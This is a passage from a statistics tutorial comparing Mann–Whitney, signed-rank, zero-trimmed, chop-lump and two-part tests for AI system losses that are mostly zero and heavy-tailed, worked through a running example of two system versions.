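where t is the number of observations that share a value, and the sum runs over all the tied values. For the three zeros, t³ − t is 24 and the variance falls from 12 to 11.4. The exact method still works if the analyst lists the 70 assignments of the midranks. In this case 22 of them are at least as extreme as the data in one direction or the other, so the p-value is 0.31.

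The correction is small unless many observations are tied. If a share q of all observations has the same value, the correction multiplies the variance by roughly 1 − q³. With half the observations tied, the variance falls by an eighth. With 99% tied, as in the running example, it falls by 97%, and an analyst who omitted the correction would use a standard error almost six times too large. According to course notes from Kenyon College (2025), any result that is significant without the correction is also significant with it. But the uncorrected test would have almost no power on data with this many ties.

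Software handles ties inconsistently. *Assumptions and testing* (2015) describes a 1999 comparison in which 11 statistics packages gave different results for the same test, mainly because of ties. In the example data, 19 of the 24 values were identical, and the post questions whether a rank test suits such data. According to *On Integer partitions* (2024), R and JMP switch to the normal approximation whenever there are ties, even in small samples, although exact algorithms exist and the R package coin includes one.

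Different ways of calculating the p-value can give noticeably different results even with few ties. Frank Wilcoxon, who published an equivalent rank-sum test in 1945, illustrated it with the percentage of flies killed by two sprays in eight trials of each. The data contained two sets of tied values. Significance's *How Frank Wilcoxon helped statisticians walk the non-parametric path* reanalyses the data and finds an exact one-sided p-value of 0.0068. The normal approximation gives 0.0077, and an "exact" calculation that ignores the ties gives 0.0089.

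### The probabilistic index

Dividing U by the number of pairs gives an estimate of the probabilistic index, the chance that a random outcome from A is worse than one from B, counting ties as half:

θ = P(A worse than B) + ½P(A and B equal)

A value of 0.5 means that neither system tends to do worse. For the original eight losses, the estimate is 13/16, or 0.81. In machine learning, the same quantity is called the AUC, the area under the ROC curve, which measures how well a score separates two classes. Here the score is the loss and the classes are the two systems.

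A confidence interval for the index needs a different variance, because the one used for the p-value assumes that the two systems have identical patterns of loss. That assumption may not hold when the estimated index is 0.81. Hoeffding's projection provides the alternative. For each loss in A, the analyst calculates the share of B's losses below it (0.5, 0.75, 1 and 1), and for each loss in B, the share of A's losses above it (1, 1, 0.75 and 0.5). Dividing the sample variance of each set by four and adding the results gives the squared standard error, so the standard error is 0.17. A simple 95% interval would run from 0.48 to 1.14, but a probability can't exceed 1. Oku describes a version that works on a logarithmic scale and stays between 0 and 1. It gives 0.33 to 0.97, which still covers most of the possible range because there are only four incidents per system.

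The Mann–Whitney test can fail as a test of medians, although many textbooks describe it as one. *The Wilcoxon–Mann–Whitney Procedure Fails as a Test of Medians* gives several counterexamples and recommends reporting the probabilistic index instead. Comparing medians reveals little about rare failures. In the running example, the median loss of both versions is zero and would stay zero even if A's incident rate were twenty times higher.

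Statisticians disagree about how to state the null hypothesis. Grendár (2025), in *Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney Test of No Group Discrimination*, argues that it should be an index of 0.5, not the usual identical distributions. He relies on a 1951 proof by van Dantzig that, at small enough significance levels, the test's chance of finding a difference approaches 1 as the sample grows only if the index is not 0.5. Fay and Proschan (2010), in *Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney or t-test*, allow one p-value to serve several hypotheses under different assumptions. Grendár is right about which differences the test can detect, but the exact p-value still depends on the hypothesis of identical distributions, because only then are the 70 assignments equally likely. An index of 0.5 does not guarantee that they are, for instance when one system's losses are much more spread out.

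When there are more than two systems, pairwise comparisons using the index can also form a cycle, so a regulator may be unable to rank the systems this way. In an example from Oku, three groups have the values (1, 6, 8), (2, 4, 9) and (3, 5, 7). If these are losses, the second group is worse than the first, the third is worse than the second, and the first is worse than the third, each in five of nine pairs.

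The Hodges–Lehmann estimate gives the difference between A and B in dollars, as the median of all the differences between a loss in A and a loss in B. For the eight losses, it is $85, compared with a difference in means of $1,282.50, and it would still be $85 if the largest loss were $5 million. Its confidence interval contains every amount that could be subtracted from A's losses without the Mann–Whitney test finding a significant difference from B's. With only eight losses, the 95% interval extends from the smallest pairwise difference, −$70, to the largest, $4,990.

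The estimate is easiest to interpret if A's losses have the same distribution as B's, shifted by a fixed amount. Such a shift is rarely plausible for AI failures, because a new version doesn't usually add $85 to the loss from every run, including the harmless ones. When nearly all runs lose nothing, most of the pairwise differences are zero, so the estimate is zero too.

### When both systems face the same scenarios

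The Mann–Whitney test treats the two groups as unrelated, but the company in the running example ran both versions in the same 50 scenarios. The company could instead calculate how much more A lost than B in each scenario, which would remove the variation caused by some scenarios being more dangerous than others. Suppose the differences in six scenarios are −$10, $20, $50, $100, $400 and $3,000.

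The sign test only counts how many differences are positive, and it leaves out scenarios in which the two versions lose the same amount. If A and B are equally likely to do worse in each remaining scenario, the number of positive differences behaves like the number of heads in six coin tosses. Five or more heads, or five or more tails, come up in 14 of the 64 possible sequences, so the p-value is 0.22.

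The Wilcoxon signed-rank test also uses the relative sizes of the differences. It ranks them by size, ignoring their signs, then adds up the ranks of the positive ones. The only negative difference is the smallest, so the positive ranks are 2 to 6 and their sum is 20 out of a possible 21. If every sign were a coin toss, four of the 64 sign patterns would be at least this extreme, which gives a p-value of 0.06.

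Ferguson shows that this rank sum combines two U-statistics. It equals the number of positive differences plus the number of pairs of differences whose sum is positive, which in this example is 5 + 15. In large samples the pair count makes up most of the total, so the test mainly checks whether two randomly chosen differences are more likely than not to have a positive sum.

The signed-rank test's extra power comes with an extra assumption. Under its null hypothesis, the differences are symmetric about zero, so a difference of +$3,000 is as likely as one of −$3,000. A course handout from MIT frames the test in terms of interchangeable versions, meaning that swapping A's and B's losses would leave their joint distribution unchanged. Interchangeability implies the symmetry, so the test is valid for the hypothesis that the version makes no difference, but not for the weaker hypothesis that each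 version does worse equally often.

Suppose A loses $1,000 more than B in half of all scenarios and $10 less in the other half. A does worse than B as often as it does better, so the sign test has no difference to detect. But if we pick two scenarios at random and add their differences (A's loss minus B's), the sum is positive three times in four, so with enough scenarios the signed-rank test will almost certainly reject. That result is useful to anyone worried about total losses, but it isn't evidence that A does worse more often.

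The signed-rank test is also less suitable for severity grades because it ranks the differences, which makes little sense when the steps between grades may be unequal. The sign test uses only which version did worse in each scenario, so it works with grades as well as with dollars.

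## How much data each test needs

On normally distributed data, the Mann–Whitney test needs only about 5% more runs than the t-test to detect the same difference, even though it ignores the size of each loss. On heavy-tailed data it can need far fewer runs than the t-test, depending on how the two systems differ.

The relative efficiency of two tests is the ratio of the sample sizes they need for the same power. If the Mann–Whitney test has an efficiency of 1.5 relative to the t-test, it has the same power with 1,000 runs as the t-test has with 1,500. The ratio can vary with the significance level, the target power and the size of the difference. The statistician E. J. G. Pitman avoided this by letting the difference shrink towards zero as the samples grow, at a rate that keeps the power of a test at the 5% significance level from approaching either 5% or 100%. If the difference stayed fixed,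 both tests would eventually detect it almost every time. The efficiencies below are Pitman efficiencies unless stated otherwise.

### Deriving the ratio

Suppose A's losses have the same continuous distribution as B's, shifted up by δ. Let σ be the standard deviation of B's losses, f their density, and n the number of runs per version. In large samples, each test's power depends on the size of the true difference, measured in standard errors.

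For the t-test, the difference in means is δ and its standard error is σ√(2/n), so

expected t = δ√n / (σ√2)

The Mann–Whitney test detects the shift only through the order of the losses. Adding δ to a loss from A changes its order relative to a loss from B only if B's was larger by less than δ. For small δ, the share of such pairs is about δ∫f², where ∫f² is the area under the squared density. This area is large when losses lie close together. The probabilistic index therefore rises from ½ to about ½ + δ∫f². From the previous section, its variance is about 1/(12n) + 1/(12n), which gives a standard error of 1/√(6n), so

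expected z = δ√(6n) × ∫f²

Both quantities grow with √n, so a test whose expected value is twice as large needs a quarter of the data. The relative efficiency is the square of the ratio:

efficiency = (expected z / expected t)² = 12σ²(∫f²)²

Wei and colleagues derive the same formula for groups of unequal size.

In an exponential distribution, small losses are the most common and larger ones are steadily rarer. If the mean loss is m, the density is f(x) = e^(−x/m)/m for positive x, and the standard deviation is also m. The squared density is e^(−2x/m)/m², and the area under it is 1/(2m). The efficiency is therefore 12m² × 1/(4m²) = 3, whatever the mean.

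| Distribution | Relative efficiency | Mann–Whitney runs that match 1,000 t-test runs |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 3/π, or 0.955 | 1,047 |
| Uniform | 1 | 1,000 |
| t with 5 degrees of freedom | 1.24 | 806 |
| Laplace | 1.5 | 667 |
| t with 3 degrees of freedom | 1.90 | 526 |
| Exponential | 3 | 333 |
| Log-normal, logarithms with standard deviation 1 | 7.35 | 136 |
| Cauchy | Infinite | – |

The Laplace distribution is two exponential distributions back to back. The t distributions are bell-shaped with Pareto-like tails, whose exponent α equals the degrees of freedom. The Cauchy distribution has infinite variance, so no number of runs is enough for the t-test. The log-normal efficiency grows very fast with the spread, reaching about 5,200 when the logarithms have a standard deviation of 2 instead of 1.

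Mood, in *On the Asymptotic Efficiency of Certain Nonparametric Two-Sample Tests*, derived the rank test's efficiency relative to the t-test on normal data as 3/π, or about 95%. A test that records only whether each value is above or below the overall median has an efficiency of 2/π, or 64%. So the full ordering keeps most of the information the t-test uses on normal data.

We can turn these ratios into sample sizes by requiring 80% power at the 5% level, which means an expected t or z of about 2.80. The t-test then requires 15.7σ²/δ² runs per version, or 392 if A's losses are higher by a fifth of a standard deviation. For the same difference, the Mann–Whitney test would need 411 if the losses were normal and 131 if they were exponential. The signed-rank test has the same efficiency of 3/π on normal data, which *Efficiency of nonparametric e-tests* (2022) describes as wasting about one observation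 in 22.

### The 0.864 bound

Hodges and Lehmann (1956), in *The Efficiency of Some Nonparametric Competitors of the t-Test*, proved that the efficiency is at least 0.864 for every continuous distribution. The worst case is a density shaped like an upside-down parabola, which has no tails. When its variance is 1, ∫f² is 0.2683, so the efficiency is 12 × 0.2683², or 0.864.

*On Hodges and Lehmann's "6/π result"* (2013) reports that using ranks loses the equivalent of at most 13.6% of the observations. This means 1,000 runs analysed with the Mann–Whitney test are at least as informative as 864 analysed with the t-test. The possible gain has no upper limit, so a tester who expects a shift and knows nothing about the tail has good reason to choose the rank test.

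But the bound covers only large samples and small shifts. Hodges and Lehmann were cautious about the limit and noted that the order in which one takes limits can matter. They also studied a different kind of efficiency, based on how quickly power approaches 1 as the sample grows and the difference stays fixed.

### How well the ratios hold in real sample sizes

For mild distributions, the formula works well even with modest samples. In *Covariate Adjustment for Wilcoxon Two Sample Statistic and Test*, Lou, Shao and colleagues (2026) simulated 5,000 experiments for each of several settings. With normal data and about 150 observations per group, the t-test detected a shift of 0.2 in 70.0% of experiments and the Mann–Whitney test in 67.9%. These rates imply an efficiency of about 0.95, almost exactly what the theory predicts.

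When Lou and colleagues used Laplace noise instead, the rates were 51.0% and 55.5%, an efficiency of only about 1.1. The table gives 1.5 for a pure Laplace distribution, but they also added a normal component to every outcome, which made the tails lighter. So an efficiency calculated for a textbook distribution can overstate the gain on data that only partly resemble it.

The exponential example is also too optimistic. With a shift of a fifth of a standard deviation, the index is 0.591, not the 0.600 that the formula assumes, so the Mann–Whitney test needs about 158 runs per version instead of 131. That is still well below 392, but the efficiency is about 2.5, not 3.

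High efficiency doesn't guarantee high power. Wei and colleagues simulated zero-inflated Cauchy data, for which the Mann–Whitney test's efficiency relative to the t-test would be infinite without the zeros. The Mann–Whitney test detected the largest difference in only 8.6% of samples of 50 and 26.2% of samples of 200, compared with 4.1% and 4.8% for the t-test.

With very small samples, the rank test may be unable to reject the null hypothesis, however different the two groups are. With three runs in each group, the ranks can be divided between the groups in only 20 ways, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 0.10. For this reason, *Nonparametric tests for differential gene expression and interaction effects* recommends at least five replicates per condition in experiments with two factors.

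Cai and colleagues report the largest simulated advantage for the rank test over the t-test. In their most extreme log-normal setting, when every value was increased by 5%, 10%, or 20%, the rank test detected the difference in 34%, 84%, and 100% of experiments, respectively, while the t-test's power stayed at about 1%. Across 15 settings with no true difference, the rank test rejected the null hypothesis between 4.6% and 5.9% of the time, so its power did not come from a higher type I error rate.

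We can check the 84% by hand. Taking logarithms doesn't change the ranks, so the rank test has the same power on the original values as on their logarithms, which are normal with a standard deviation of 7 and differ between groups by a shift of log 1.1, or 0.095. With 100,000 users per group, the expected z is about 2.97, which gives a power of 84%. The efficiency formula above applies to adding a fixed amount to the values, but Cai and colleagues multiplied them, so their result is not an example of that formula.

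### When the difference is not a shift

As we saw with the Hodges–Lehmann estimate, AI harms rarely differ by a pure shift. Among harmful runs, a change to a system is unlikely to add the same amount to a $20 loss and a $9,000 one. The formula also fails when many losses are exactly zero, because a shift of even one cent would put every harmless run of A above every harmless run of B. The next section deals with zeros.

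It is more plausible that a change multiplies losses, for instance because an agent runs for 10% longer before someone stops it. A small percentage increase in every loss shifts the logarithms, and the efficiency becomes

12(σ/μ)²(∫g²)²

where μ is the mean loss and g is the density of the logarithms of the losses. The two kinds of change can give very different answers.

| Distribution of losses | Efficiency if every loss rises by the same amount | Efficiency if every loss rises by the same percentage |
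|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 3 | 0.75 |
| Log-normal, logarithms with standard deviation 1 | 7.35 | 1.64 |
| Log-normal, logarithms with standard deviation 2 | 5,162 | 12.8 |
| Pareto, α = 3 | 14.9 | 9 |

For exponential losses, the Mann–Whitney test needs a third as much data as the t-test when the distributions differ by a shift, but a third more when they differ in scale. Its relative efficiency in the scale case is 0.75, which is below the Hodges–Lehmann bound of 0.864 because that bound applies only to shifts. For the heavier-tailed losses, the rank test still needs less data than the t-test under a scale difference, but its advantage is much smaller than you would expect from the usual efficiency table.

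If losses are log-normal, a t-test on their logarithms is slightly better still, because the logarithms are normal and a percentage increase in losses shifts them all by the same amount. *Problems with Using the Normal Distribution* recommends this test for small samples. It can't include runs that lost nothing, because zero has no logarithm.

The ranking of the tests reverses when a change affects only the largest losses. Suppose A's losses follow a Pareto distribution with an α of 3, and B is identical except that a payment limit reduces every loss in the worst 1% to the 99th percentile. The limit affects the comparison between a run of A and a run of B only when both are in the worst 1%, which happens in one pair in 10,000. In those pairs A is always worse, instead of half the time, so the index is 0.50005. The Mann–Whitney test would need more than 500 million runs per version for 80%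 power. The t-test would need about 17,000, although this figure relies on a normal approximation that is rough with a tail this heavy.

*Another Argument in Favour of Wilcoxon's Signed Rank Test* (2013) studies a similar case, in which an intervention affects only a small fraction of the observations. Suppose unaffected values are normal with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and affected ones have a mean of μ and the same variance. The efficiency of the signed-rank test relative to the t-test is then

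3[2Φ(μ/√2) − 1]²/μ²

where Φ is the probability that a standard normal value is below the number in brackets. (The paper prints 9 in place of 3, but only 3 gives the known value of 3/π when μ is small.) The efficiency is 0.81 when μ is 1, 0.31 when it is 3, and 0.03 when it is 10. Once an affected value exceeds nearly all the others, making it larger no longer changes its rank, but it keeps raising the mean. The t-test can benefit only if the sample contains enough affected runs. With a single enormous loss, t stays close to 1, as in the running example.

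Sometimes the two tests test different hypotheses, and then a ratio of sample sizes has no meaning. *t-tests, non-parametric tests, and large studies* (Fagerland, 2012) compared skewed distributions with equal means and equal medians, but with standard deviations that differed by 10%. With 1,000 observations per group from gamma distributions (a family that includes the exponential), the t-test rejected 5.1% of the time and the Mann–Whitney test 99%. With log-normal distributions, the rates were 4.9% and 28%. The Mann–Whitney rejections were correct, since the index was 0.56 in the first case and 0.52 in the second, rather than 0.5. But it would have been wrong to conclude from them that one group had a higher average, because the means were equal.

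Fagerland's advice to use the t-test almost exclusively in large studies of means, even with severely skewed data, goes too far for AI losses. The most extreme distributions in the study had a skewness coefficient of 4. A log-normal distribution whose mean is 156 times its median, like the curve fitted to cyber losses, has a coefficient of nearly four million.

*Stop Using the Wilcoxon Test* (Urbano, 2026) makes a related case against using the signed-rank test to compare search engines. When the differences between two engines are not symmetric, the test can reject the hypothesis of equal means far too often, and more data makes this worse. Urbano finds that the t-test performs well. However, search scores usually lie between 0 and 1, so no single query can dominate the average. The advice therefore applies much better to AI benchmarks with bounded scores than to losses in dollars.

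### When the two systems did different work

All of these comparisons assume that the two groups faced similar tasks. In the running example they did, because the company ran both versions in the same 50 scenarios. Data from real use may not meet this assumption. If cautious customers choose B and adventurous ones choose A, A may cause more harm even if the two versions are equally safe. This is called confounding, and it occurs when something that affects the outcome also affects which version a run uses. Using a rank test instead of a t-test doesn't prevent it.

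Wei and colleagues propose a U-statistic that adjusts for recorded characteristics of each run, called covariates, such as the type of task. It combines two models. One estimates π, the probability that a run with given covariates uses A. The other estimates g_ij, the expected value of the kernel if run i uses A and run j uses B. The statistic is the average, over all ordered pairs of runs, of

g_ij + [z_i(1 − z_j) / (π_i(1 − π_j))] × (h_ij − g_ij)

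where z is 1 for a run of A and 0 for a run of B, and h_ij is the observed kernel value. The second term is zero unless run i really used A and run j really used B.

The method starts with a prediction for every pair and corrects it using the pairs that occurred. The prediction error for a pair that had a 10% chance of occurring counts ten times, to represent similar pairs that are missing. The estimate approaches the true value as the sample grows if either the predictions or the probabilities are right, so statisticians call it doubly robust. This works because correct predictions have errors that average to zero whatever the weights, while correct probabilities give weights that make the errors cancel any bias in the predictions. If both are right, the estimate also has the smallest possible variance in large samples among well-behaved estimators that make no assumption about the shape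 of the distribution.

To test the method, Wei and colleagues simulated 200 observations with one covariate, w. Each unit of w raised the outcome by one unit, and the true treatment effect was 0.5. The probability of treatment depended on −0.2w + 0.6w², so observations with very high or very low values of w were more likely to be treated.

| Noise | Power: doubly robust U | Power: regression | Power: Mann–Whitney | Type I error rate: Mann–Whitney |
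|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.750 | 0.940 | 0.299 | 0.185 |
| Log-normal | 0.610 | 0.435 | 0.235 | 0.150 |
| Cauchy | 0.660 | 0.435 | 0.310 | 0.149 |

The doubly robust test and regression can be compared fairly because both adjust for w and both had type I error rates between 4% and 5.5%. Regression was clearly better on normal data, where it is the ideal method, and worse on log-normal data. Its reported power of 0.435 on Cauchy data is doubtful. Regression's power should be close to its type I error rate when the noise has infinite variance, and 0.435 is also the figure given for log-normal data, so it may be a copying error.

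The Mann–Whitney column is a poor guide to how the plain rank test would perform in a controlled evaluation. That test ignored w and rejected 15% to 19% of the time when the treatment had no effect, so its power isn't comparable with that of the other two. The simulation's settings also imply that w alone lowered the treated group's average outcome by about 0.12 relative to the untreated group, which offset about a quarter of the true effect. Giving both systems the same tasks, or assigning tasks at random, removes this confounding without any model.

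With 50 observations, the doubly robust test's power on log-normal data fell to 0.260, though regression's was even lower, at 0.190. When Wei and colleagues deliberately used a wrong model for the treatment probabilities, the doubly robust test's power with 200 observations fell from 0.610 to 0.515 and its type I error rate rose to 7%. The test also can't correct for anything unrecorded. If a company doesn't know which customers were adventurous, neither model can account for their behaviour.

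Covariates are useful even without confounding, because they explain some of the variation between runs. In Lou and colleagues' simulations with random assignment and about 150 observations per group, adjusting the Mann–Whitney test for two covariates raised its power from 67.9% to 90.4% on normal data and from 55.5% to 74.7% with Laplace noise. Those gains are much larger than the differences between the unadjusted rank test and the t-test in the same simulations. A t-test can also use covariates, but Lou and colleagues did not compare their adjusted rank test with an adjusted t-test.

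## When almost every outcome is zero

The efficiencies in the previous section assume continuous losses, but in the running example 990 of the 1,000 runs had a loss of exactly zero. With that many ties, the Mann–Whitney test measures something different.

Comparing each run of A with each run of B gives 250,000 pairs. A is worse in 3,993 of them and B in 991, while the other 245,016 are ties between two harmless runs. Counting ties as half, U is 126,501, which is 1,501 more than the 125,000 expected if both versions had the same distribution of losses. The probabilistic index is 0.506. The tie-corrected standard error of U is 787, so z is 1.91 and the p-value is 0.056.

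A test that ignores the amounts altogether gives the same answer. The two-proportion test divides the difference between the incident rates by its standard error:

z = (0.016 − 0.004) / √(2 × 0.01 × 0.99 / 500) = 1.91

where 0.01 is the incident rate in both groups combined.

### Why ranks turn into counts

A harmful run outranks every harmless run of the other version, whatever it cost. A's eight incidents are therefore worse than B's 498 harmless runs in 3,984 pairs, and B's two incidents are worse than A's 492 harmless runs in 984 pairs. Only 16 pairs compare two harmful runs, and A is worse in nine of them and B in seven. If k_A and k_B are the numbers of incidents in two groups of n runs, and w_A and w_B are the numbers of these harmful pairs in which each version is worse, then

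U − n²/2 = n(k_A − k_B)/2 + (w_A − w_B)/2

In the example this is 1,500 + 1, so the number of incidents accounts for all but one of the 1,501 points. z would have been 1.92 if each of A's incidents had cost more than either of B's, and 1.90 if each had cost less.

Severity has slightly more influence on the exact p-value, where it acts as a tiebreaker. The permutation test reassigns the ten harmful runs at random. Splits of 10–0 and 9–1 are always more extreme than the observed data. An 8–2 split counts towards the p-value only if its severities are at least as unfavourable to the version with eight incidents as those observed. Of the 45 possible 8–2 splits, 20 meet this condition, and the resulting p-value is 0.059. Fisher's exact test, which uses only the counts, includes all 45 and gives 0.11.

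### What a count gains and loses

When two systems differ only in how often they fail, ignoring the amounts is an advantage. Suppose a run causes an incident with a small probability p, and X is the severity of an incident. The mean loss per run is pE[X], where E denotes an average over all possible incidents, and its variance is close to pE[X²]. If A's incident rate is higher by δ and the severities have the same distribution, then with n runs per version

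expected t = δE[X]√n / √(2pE[X²])

expected z of a count test = δ√n / √(2p)

Squaring the ratio, as before, shows that the t-test needs E[X²]/(E[X])² times as much data to match a count test.

| Severity of an incident | Data the t-test needs, relative to a count test |
|---|---|
| Always the same | 1 |
| Exponential | 2 |
| Log-normal, logarithms with standard deviation 1 | 2.7 |
| Log-normal, logarithms with standard deviation 1.5 | 9.5 |
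| Log-normal, logarithms with standard deviation 2 | 55 |
| Pareto, α of 2 or less | Infinite |

If the true incident rates were 1.6% and 0.4%, a count test would need about 1,100 runs per version for 80% power. With log-normal severities whose logarithms have a standard deviation of 1.5, the t-test would need about 10,300. The severities carry no information about the difference here, so including them only adds noise. The plain Mann–Whitney test is nearly as efficient as the count test.

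But the rank test, like the count test, can miss a difference in severity. Suppose A and B each had five incidents in 500 runs, and A's least severe incident was worse than B's most severe. All 25 pairs of incidents would favour B, but they would raise U only 12.5 above its expected value under the null hypothesis, and z would be 0.016.

### Removing zeros from both groups

The zero-trimmed test is designed to recover the information about severity. Alfred Hallstrom proposed it in 2010 for groups of equal size. *Truncated Rank-Based Tests for Two-Part Models with Excessive Zeros and Applications* (Wang, Chen and Li, 2022) extended it to unequal groups for data on gut bacteria, where most species are absent from most people.

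1. Find the larger of the two incident rates, which is A's 1.6%.
2. Keep the worst 1.6% of runs in each group. This removes 492 zeros from each and leaves eight runs of A, all harmful, and eight runs of B, two harmful and six harmless.
3. Calculate U for the remaining 16 runs. A is worse in 57 of the 64 pairs, 25 more than the 32 expected under the null hypothesis.
4. Divide this excess by a standard error that allows for the fact that the data determined how many zeros to remove.

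The counts contribute 24 points of the excess of 25, and the severities contribute 1. Before trimming, the ratio was 1,500 to 1, so trimming gives severity about 60 times as much weight relative to the counts.

To see when this helps, let θ_A and θ_B be the true incident rates, θ their average, θ_max the larger one and δ the difference θ_A − θ_B. Let Δ be the probabilistic index among harmful runs only, minus ½. Wang and colleagues' formula for the efficiency of the trimmed test relative to the plain one is then

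efficiency = (1/θ²) × (1 − θ + θ²/3)/(4/3 − θ) × [(θ_Aθ_BΔ + δθ_max/2) / (θ_Aθ_BΔ + δ/2)]²

The formula has two simple limits. If only severity differs, δ is zero and the last factor is 1, so the efficiency is close to 3/(4θ²) when incidents are rare, or about 7,500 at an incident rate of 1%. If only the rate differs, and only slightly, Δ is zero and the last factor is about θ², so the efficiency is about 0.75. Wei and colleagues derive the same two limits.

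The loss of a quarter comes from the random ordering of severities. Trimming shrinks both the signal and the noise from the counts until this ordering makes up a quarter of the variance of U, compared with practically none in the untrimmed test. When the severities don't differ, the ordering adds noise but no signal.

The 7,500-fold gain is less useful than it sounds, because the plain test has so little power to begin with. Suppose both versions fail in 1% of runs and a random incident from A is worse than one from B 65% of the time. To reach 80% power, the plain test would need about 170 million runs per version. The trimmed test would need about 23,000, which would contain about 230 incidents.

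Trimming makes the test more efficient even if the versions differ mostly in how often they fail, provided the version that fails more often also tends to fail more severely. If failure rates are near 1% and A fails 10% more often than B, the trimmed test is more efficient once the index among harmful runs exceeds about 0.51.

Differences in frequency and severity can cancel when they point in opposite directions. Suppose A fails in 1.1% of runs and B in 0.9%, but A's incident is worse in only 39% of pairs made up of one harmful run from each. The two terms in the trimmed statistic then add up to zero, and the test will not reveal a difference however much data is collected. Wang and colleagues think it very unlikely that studies of bacteria would involve a conflict strong enough to make trimming counterproductive. Such a conflict is quite plausible for AI systems, because a new safeguard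 may stop many small failures while leaving the large ones or even adding a few.

### Why two formulas disagree on the same data

Wang and colleagues and Wei and colleagues use the same trimmed statistic but estimate its variance differently. For equal groups of n runs, Wang and colleagues use

variance = n³θ³(4/3 − θ)/2

with θ set to the average of the two observed incident rates. For the running example this gives a standard error of 9.1, so z is 25/9.1, or 2.75, and the p-value is 0.006. Wei and colleagues instead use

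variance = (n³/4) × θ_max² × [θ_A(1 − θ_A) + θ_B(1 − θ_B)] + k_Ak_B(k_A + k_B)/12

with the observed rates. The standard error is now 13.1, z is 1.91 and the p-value is 0.056. An analyst could report strong evidence against A or no significant difference, depending on which formula the software contains.

The disagreement arises because the size of the trimmed sample is random. In groups of equal size, the part of the statistic that depends on counts is half the product of the larger count and the difference between the counts, which here is 8 × 6/2 = 24. If ten incidents fall at random between two identical versions, a 5–5 split gives 0, a 7–3 split gives 14 and an 8–2 split gives 24. An uneven split raises both the difference and the larger count that multiplies it, so large values are more common than they would be with a fixed multiplier. Wang and colleagues' formula in effect fixes the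 multiplier at the average count of five. Wei and colleagues use the observed larger rate, which appears in both the statistic and its standard error and nearly cancels out. The result is close to the two-proportion test, so z returns to 1.91.

The two formulas would agree if there were thousands of incidents and no real difference between the groups, because the larger rate would then be close to the average. They disagree when there are only ten incidents. We can calculate their type I error rates by listing all the ways ten incidents could fall between two groups of 500. At the 5% level, the error rate is about 15% for Wang and colleagues' formula and about 5.6% for Wei and colleagues'. Trimming the zeros and then running an ordinary Mann–Whitney test gives a p-value of 0.007 in the example, but this method's type I error rate would be about 25% because the test does not account for trimming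 always leaving one group with no zeros.

Published simulations show a milder form of the same tendency. With groups of 20 and 30 and half the values zero, Wang and colleagues' test rejected 5.4% of the time at the 5% level and 0.22% of the time at the 0.1% level. They recommend permutation for small samples. Wei and colleagues' version rejected too rarely, as little as 2.3% of the time in samples of 50 with the highest share of zeros they tried.

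A permutation test avoids the choice between formulas. For each reassignment of the harmful runs, the analyst trims the zeros again and recalculates the statistic. In the running example, the p-value is 0.059, the same as for the untrimmed rank test. Trimming changes the size of the statistic but hardly changes the order of the reassignments from least to most extreme. The most lopsided 7–3 split reaches 24.5, below the observed 25, so the same reassignments are at least as extreme as the data with or without trimming.

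Wang and colleagues found something similar in real data when they compared 60 groups of bacteria in 26 healthy children and 85 with Crohn's disease. At the 5% level, the trimmed test found differences in 23 of the 60 groups and the plain test in 20. One group was absent from 98% of the patients, and 100,000 permutations gave it p-values of 0.016 with trimming and 0.017 without. The R code *Modified Wilcoxon rank test (ZIW) for zero-inflated data* uses permutation only if the analyst turns it on.

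### The chop-lump test

*Chop-lump Tests for Vaccine Trials* (Follmann, Fay and Proschan, 2007) describes a permutation version of trimming that predates Hallstrom's paper. The test was designed for vaccines that may not prevent infection but may make it milder. Most volunteers in these trials never catch the disease and score zero, so the trials have the same structure as an AI evaluation. The test "chops" an equal proportion of zeros from both groups and compares the remaining "lump" of data, using either averages or ranks. Follmann and colleagues prove that in large samples the rank version is always more powerful than the plain Mann–Whitney test against small differences, provided the infection rates are equal.

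The chop-lump test differs from a simple permutation of the trimmed statistic only in that, after each reassignment, it divides the statistic by a standard error calculated from the remaining lump. This prevents uneven splits from dominating merely because they leave a bigger lump, and it gives severity more weight. *Permutation Test for Some Positive and Many Zero Responses* (Fay, 2024), the manual for the R package, notes that the p-value is valid because the chopping is part of every reassignment. The package lists all the possibilities when there are few non-zero values and otherwise uses an approximation or random reassignments.

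For the running example, the rank version gives a p-value of about 0.08, higher than the 0.059 from the other permutation tests, because A and B differ mainly in their number of incidents. When A and B have five incidents each and all of A's are more severe than B's, the chop-lump test instead gives a lower p-value, 0.09, compared with 0.30 for the unstandardised trimmed statistic and 0.75 for the plain rank test.

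### Testing rate and severity separately

Peter Lachenbruch's two-part test, first published in 1976, keeps the two questions apart until the last step. Wagner, Robertson and Harris (2011), in *Application of Two-Part Statistics for Comparison of Sequence Variant Counts*, describe a version based on ranks:

X² = Z² + W²

Z is the two-proportion statistic for all runs, and W is the Mann–Whitney z for the harmful runs alone. If neither the rate of harmful runs nor their severity differs, then in large samples X² follows a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom, the distribution of the sum of two squared, independent standard normal values.

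For the running example, Z² is 3.64. Among the harmful runs, U is 9 and its expected value is 8, so W² is only 0.07. The total of 3.70 gives a p-value of 0.16. The combined test is less sensitive to a difference in rate alone because it also allows for a difference in severity. Neuhäuser, Boes and Jöckel (2005), in *Two-part permutation tests for DNA methylation and microarray data*, point out that the 5% threshold rises from 3.84 for one squared statistic to 5.99 for two. If only one part differs, the combined test needs about 23% more data for 80% power than a test of that part alone.

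The example also has too few incidents for the chi-squared approximation. Wagner and colleagues recommend the normal approximation for W only if each group has more than ten non-zero values, and version B has two. Neuhäuser and colleagues therefore calculate the p-value by permuting the labels of all observations, including zeros. They found that this usually gave smaller p-values than the approximation, but in the running example it gives a slightly larger one, 0.18.

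| Test | p-value: running example (8 incidents v 2) | p-value: 5 incidents each, all of A's costlier |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Mann–Whitney, tie-corrected | 0.056 | 0.99 |
| Plain Mann–Whitney, permutation | 0.059 | 0.75 |
| Trimmed, variance from average rate | 0.006 | 0.17 |
| Trimmed, variance from larger rate | 0.056 | 0.17 |
| Trimmed, permutation | 0.059 | 0.30 |
| Chop-lump, ranks | 0.08 | 0.09 |
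| Two-part, chi-squared | 0.16 | 0.03 |
| Two-part, permutation | 0.18 | 0.03 |
| Mann–Whitney on harmful runs only, exact | 0.89 | 0.008 |

In the running example, no test finds a significant difference, apart from the p-value of 0.006, which is an artefact of the variance formula. In the other case, the tests give widely different results, and those that treat severity separately do best.

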